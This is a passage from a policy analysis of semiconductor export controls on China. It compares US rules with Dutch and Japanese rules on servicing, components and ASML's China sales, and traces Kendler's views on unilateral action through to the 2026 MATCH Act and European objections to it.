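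If that account is right, this is the backfill that the January 2023 understanding was supposed to prevent. But the letter gives no source or sales figure, and its authors had spoken to American equipment companies with an obvious interest. Tokyo Electron also had its own reasons to develop better etching machines for customers everywhere. The example shows that the Japanese rules allowed backfill, but it is weaker evidence of how much took place.

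### Who could repair them, and who could supply the parts?

Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, adjustment and replacement parts, so a government can reduce a factory's output by restricting servicing, even if the factory keeps its machines. The American rule covered servicing because it limited help from Americans even when no American goods were supplied.

*Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (Harrell, 2024) identified servicing as an area where American controls still went further than allied ones as of May 2024, because allied governments had not stopped their citizens from maintaining machines already in China. The Dutch regulation does cover software and technology for the machines on its list, which gives the Dutch government some control over their upkeep. But EU law restricts technical assistance mainly where it could serve a military purpose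 or weapons of mass destruction, so an ordinary service visit to a commercial factory is harder to stop.

The three countries' controls also differ on components. CSIS explains that the American restrictions on selling equipment also cover its components. The United States also controls items that would help China build its own chipmaking machines. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the Chinese lithography company, needs foreign light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers. The Dutch and Japanese lists mostly describe complete machines, so a part sold to a Chinese toolmaker can fall outside them unless another entry covers it.

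Kendler warned the Senate Banking Committee that imposing export controls without allies could encourage foreign companies to "design out" American components. A European machine with no American parts would be harder for Washington to regulate, and the American parts supplier would lose a customer.

### How often did officials say no?

Lofgren and Padilla called allied licensing systems "much more lenient" than the American presumption of denial. Licensing policy is the hardest part of the comparison to check, because a government can change how it decides applications without changing any published rule. CSIS had warned that a Dutch move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial might never become public.

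Dutch practice was sometimes stricter than the wording of the rules implied. The government had kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of China by not granting licences. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the government had partially revoked a licence for two newer immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a few Chinese customers. The Dutch published no presumption of denial, but that is poor evidence that they would approve a sale. For less advanced machines, though, Chinese buyers often needed no licence.

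### What happened to ASML's sales in China?

Lofgren and Padilla cited a 161 per cent rise in ASML's Chinese revenue between 2022 and 2023 as evidence that allied controls had done little to keep companies out of that market. ASML's annual reports show a rise of about 150 per cent, followed by a further rise in 2024.

| Year | ASML's total sales | Sales to China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
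| 2022 | €21.2 billion | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €27.6 billion | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | €10.2 billion | 36% |

In 2025 China still bought about a third of ASML's machines by value.

Most of the 2023 increase in ASML's sales in China came from products the rules did not cover. ASML had Dutch licences to keep shipping its newer immersion machines until the end of that year. In January 2024 it estimated that export controls would affect 10 to 15 per cent of its 2023 sales in China, or roughly €0.7 billion to €1.1 billion. Those sales had risen by about €4.3 billion in 2023. Even if all the affected sales were extra purchases made before the restrictions took effect, they would explain at most about a quarter of the rise.

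ASML attributed much of the rest to a backlog of Chinese orders. It said it had filled fewer than half of those orders over the previous two years and could catch up in 2023 when customers elsewhere delayed deliveries.

Fear of later restrictions almost certainly mattered as well. Harrell pointed to trade data suggesting that Chinese chipmakers had bought equipment faster in the months before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect. Almost six months passed between Schreinemacher's announcement and the start of Dutch licensing, which gave them time to buy ahead. A factory might also buy a permitted machine early because it expected the next rule to cover that machine. ASML does not break down its sales by customers' motives, so nobody outside the company can say how much of its permitted sales went to stockpiles.

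ASML's sales figures show how much the company still had to lose if the Dutch accepted the American rules in full. The figures are not evidence that the controls failed, because the controls were meant to limit advanced chipmaking, not ASML's revenue.

### Why the allies stopped where they did

Schreinemacher gave parliament three aims in March 2023: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence on others, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The last aim helps to explain the narrow list, because ASML pays for its research out of its sales. In August 2024, Prime Minister Dick Schoof said his government would take ASML's economic interests into account when deciding on further restrictions. A week later the government extended licensing to the older immersion machines anyway, and the trade minister, Reinette Klever, cited increased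 security risks.

Nishimura described Japan's rules as a way to prevent military use of its technology and meet its responsibilities for international peace, not as support for the broader American effort to hold back Chinese chipmaking. A government worried about military use can require licenses for the most sensitive machines and judge each sale. But the American rule was meant to stop Chinese-owned factories from making advanced chips at all, so it also had to cover the ordinary machines, spare parts and engineers that those factories depend on.

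## When did she think the United States should act without its allies?

Kendler preferred to act with allies, but she accepted unilateral controls when the United States dominated the supply of a technology, which she thought was rare, or when a danger was too pressing to wait for other governments. She cited urgency to defend the controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, although urgency does not stop a foreign competitor from making the sale.

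### Why she thought unilateral controls usually failed

Kendler used the phrase "damming half the river" to warn about backfill. If a Japanese toolmaker takes the sale that an American one has to refuse, China loses little, and the Japanese company has more money to spend on its next model. The damage could grow if foreign manufacturers also redesigned their products to avoid American parts.

She treated these losses as a security problem as well as a commercial one. In July 2024 she told the Senate Banking Committee that American technological leadership was part of national security, and that without multilateral controls "we may fail".

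At Stanford in November 2023, Kendler acknowledged that a unilateral control could work if American companies had a real monopoly on a critical technology. But she said such monopolies were less common than some policymakers imagined, and that a technology that dominated the market might not keep its position. She added that the law had directed her bureau for more than fifty years to consider whether buyers could get an item elsewhere before restricting it.

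She also thought unilateral controls were justified when American values required them. In those cases, she seemed to accept that a foreign supplier might take the sale. At the July 2024 hearing, Senator Tim Scott complained that a South Carolina firearms company had lost export licences for Ecuador, and that suppliers in Brazil, the Czech Republic and China had filled the orders. Some of the denials he read out came from the State Department, not from Kendler's bureau. She did not dispute that other suppliers had stepped in. She said her bureau's rule aimed to keep American guns away from criminals and gangs, and presumed denial only for non-government buyers in 36 high-risk countries.

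A rule like that can keep American guns out of a crime even if the buyer gets a gun elsewhere. The chip controls had to do more, because they were meant to keep China from getting the technology at all.

### "We could not wait"

Kendler admitted at Stanford that the controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not multilateral. "We could not wait," she said, because the misuse of an emerging technology had created a deep security concern. Taken literally, this conflicts with her argument about the river, because even a control justified by a pressing danger fails if China can buy the same thing elsewhere.

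Most of the conflict disappears for chips. The foreign direct product rule let the United States require licenses for advanced chips made in Taiwan, so it could restrict most of the world's supply on its own. This was close to the monopoly she had described, although it depended on American tools and software instead of American factories.

However, legal authority over chip sales did not guarantee that the United States could stop them. At the 2024 hearing, Senator John Kennedy cited a Wall Street Journal report that at least 70 distributors were offering restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, and an estimate that 12,500 AI chips had already reached China. Kendler said she could not speak to the estimate but that her bureau was cracking down on illicit networks. Smuggling on that scale would weaken the control but not make it pointless, because a company training a large AI model needs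 many thousands of chips, as well as people to maintain them.

Equipment is the harder case because China could still buy immersion lithography machines from ASML the day after the October 2022 rule took effect. For etching and deposition machines, Dutch and Japanese companies needed time to develop substitutes, so an American control could remain effective for a while even if no ally joined it. Washington could use that time to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to join, but the control's lasting success would depend on whether they did. Kendler did not make this argument, but it is probably the best way to reconcile her two claims.

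By the time of the Stanford speech, the Netherlands and Japan had adopted their own rules. Export Compliance Daily took "could not wait" to refer to the October 2023 update. The United States still lacked agreement in a formal regime at that point, and waiting for Wassenaar would have meant waiting for Russia to agree.

### "A heavy measure"

If the allies did not go far enough, Washington could also apply the foreign direct product rule to their machines. When Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Kendler in July 2024 when the United States might do this, she spoke about the importance of coalitions and the allies' "comparable" controls. He pointed out that he had asked "when and if", and tried again. He said the rule was obviously escalatory but might get people's attention.

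Kendler replied that her bureau had increasingly used the rule and that it was "a heavy measure". She offered to talk to him about when it might be appropriate. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Presses BIS About Possible Use of FDP Rule* reported that she declined to say whether the bureau would use it for chip equipment.

She may have had a good reason to be vague. Her bureau was pressing both governments for stronger controls. Ruling the measure out in public would have weakened the bureau's position, and threatening to use it might have offended the people she wanted to persuade. But she never said publicly how much allied reluctance would justify overriding an ally, which leaves a large gap in her account of unilateral action.

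The measure is drastic because it takes a decision away from another government. The Dutch government already decides which Chinese customers may buy ASML's best machines. If Washington claimed jurisdiction over those machines, a Dutch licence would no longer be enough to sell them to China.

### What did acting alone cost American companies?

At the same hearing, Scott and Senator Katie Britt cited a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study. Scott said it had found that the Biden administration's controls caused lower profits, job losses and $130 billion in financial losses across the semiconductor industry. Britt said it raised questions about unilateral controls, which could reduce American companies' revenue and market value while pushing Chinese firms to develop their own technology.

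Scott's summary was misleading. The $130 billion was an estimated fall in the stock market value of American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. Not all of those suppliers were chip companies, and some of the controls began before Biden took office. A fall in share prices also reflects what investors expect, not money a company has already lost. But the study also found lower profits and employment at the affected suppliers, so some of the harm was more immediate.

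These losses are weaker evidence against unilateral controls in particular, because an American company that cannot sell to a Chinese factory loses the sale whether or not Japan adopts the same rule. An allied control can, however, prevent a Japanese competitor from taking that sale and using the money to improve its products.

Britt asked how Kendler would balance security against the cost to Americans. Kendler said her bureau struggled with that question every day. She said national security came first, but working with allies and targeting only the most advanced chips could limit the harm. She gave no estimate of what the controls had cost.

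### Did moving first bring the allies along?

The timing supports the view that it did, since both allies published their rules within nine months of the American one. By then the United States had already accepted the costs it was asking them to share.

The timing does not prove that the American rule caused the others. The Dutch had kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, and both governments gave their own security reasons in 2023. American pressure probably affected how quickly they acted and which machines they chose.

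The loss of goodwill is harder to measure. In September 2024, the Dutch government decided to license exports of ASML's older immersion machines itself, which suggests that it objected less to the restriction than to Washington's control over it.

### The December 2024 equipment rule

On 2 December 2024, about seven weeks before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment but exempted the two countries whose companies Van Hollen had mentioned.

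The rule had two parts. One covered certain advanced foreign-made machines going anywhere in China. The other covered a wider range of foreign-made equipment going to particular Chinese companies on the Entity List, mainly those that the US government linked to advanced chipmaking. A foreign machine could fall under either part because it contained a chip made with American technology, as almost every modern machine does.

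The bureau exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, because it expected them to run similar controls. It did not exempt exports from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. A Japanese toolmaker therefore needed only the Japanese government's permission to ship a covered machine from Japan, while a company shipping a similar machine from Singapore needed an American licence.

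The equipment exemption fits Kendler's stated preference fairly well because, like the exemption for partners in the Russia coalition, it left willing governments in charge of their own exporters. But South Korea and Taiwan had also joined that coalition and did not get the equipment exemption, so general cooperation with Washington was not enough to qualify.

The rule also gave Washington more leverage over the countries it exempted. It established a legal basis for controlling machines like ASML's and Tokyo Electron's, and a later administration could remove a country from the exemption list. Allies' consent still mattered, but a government that withheld it now risked losing its exemption.

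### Pressure on allies after Biden

At Stanford, Kendler praised the authorisations that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese factories without a separate licence each time. She presented them as a way to keep American controls from harming an ally's economy. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who had replaced Alan Estevez as Under Secretary in the Trump administration, warned the companies that he wanted to end the authorisations. The bureau revoked them in August and later replaced them with one-year approvals.

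The administration was less consistent about China itself. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* noted that yearly updates to the chip and equipment controls had stopped after December 2024, and that officials had argued over letting China buy Nvidia's H20 and then H200 chips. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Washington was allowing H200 sales case by case by December 2026. Those sales made it harder to ask the Dutch to give up more of ASML's Chinese business. They also gave members of Congress a reason to write controls into law.

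### The MATCH Act

The Dutch are most worried about the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. House members introduced it on 2 April 2026, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the Senate version, S. 4281, on 13 April. His co-sponsors included Andy Kim, who had asked Kendler two years earlier which lessons from the Russia coalition might apply to China.

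The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) describes a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives as the "most sustainable path to alignment", much as Kendler had, but it gives diplomats only 150 days to reach one.

Within that time, an allied country that makes the equipment would have to block sales of listed machines, including every immersion lithography machine, to anywhere in China except existing foreign-owned factories. It would also have to refuse licences for a much wider range of equipment, parts and repairs going to advanced Chinese-owned factories. This second requirement covers any factory belonging to SMIC, Huawei or several other named companies, even one that makes older chips.

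If an ally did not comply, the Commerce and State Departments would have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would materially harm national security. Commerce would then impose American controls on that country's equipment. The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking verifiable steps to comply. Commerce could lift the American controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them if the ally weakened its rules.

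The "comparable" controls that Kendler described in 2024 would fall well short of this standard. The bill targets the gaps that remained in Dutch and Japanese rules on factories, servicing and components, and gives officials little room to accept an ally's controls as good enough.

The bill would also make it much harder for foreign toolmakers to escape the controls by replacing American parts. It would cover any foreign machine that contains American content or a chip made with American technology, so a toolmaker would have to replace those chips as well as its American components. That is unrealistic for most companies in the near future, but the bill would give them a stronger reason to try over a longer period.

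FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, supports the bill because American toolmakers face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. It also argues that Chinese buyers can use front companies to get around restrictions on named firms. Kendler worried about the same competitive disadvantage, but she treated it as a reason to win allies over. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, said the House bills would make it harder for China to exploit gaps.

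Reuters reported in *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* that the bill's sponsors had already removed some restrictions after objections from allies and American technology companies, but had kept the countrywide limit on ASML's immersion machines.

### The allies object

The Dutch government began lobbying in Washington well before the bill neared a vote. By late June 2026, cabinet members were there for the second time in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains, hoping to reassure Congress that it was a reliable partner.

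Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that in November the Dutch government called the US bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales unacceptable between partners. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China, according to Quell (2026) in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. Whether ASML would lose all its Chinese business depends on the bill's final text. ASML also sells older lithography machines that do not use immersion, but a ban on servicing would affect customers who already own its equipment.

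Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of POLITICO's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič: "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Germany has a commercial interest too, because its companies Zeiss and Trumpf are important suppliers to ASML.

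Šefčovič also said that European controls were effective and there was "no leakage". That may be true of sales the European rules prohibit, but the American complaint is mostly about sales and repairs those rules allow. The two sides disagree about how much of China's chip industry to restrict, so enforcing the existing rules better would not resolve the dispute.

### Where the bill stands

By July 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a version of the MATCH Act, and senators planned to attach it and two AI chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who now chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December. In 2024 he had criticised the cost of Biden's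 chip controls but also warned that China could buy the same equipment from America's friends.

Faisal said Scott's approval was the last needed to add three export control bills to the defence package, which congressional leaders had not yet published. Congress is due to vote later in December, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026). Sjoerdsma still wants changes to the Match Act and says the Netherlands cannot accept it becoming law.
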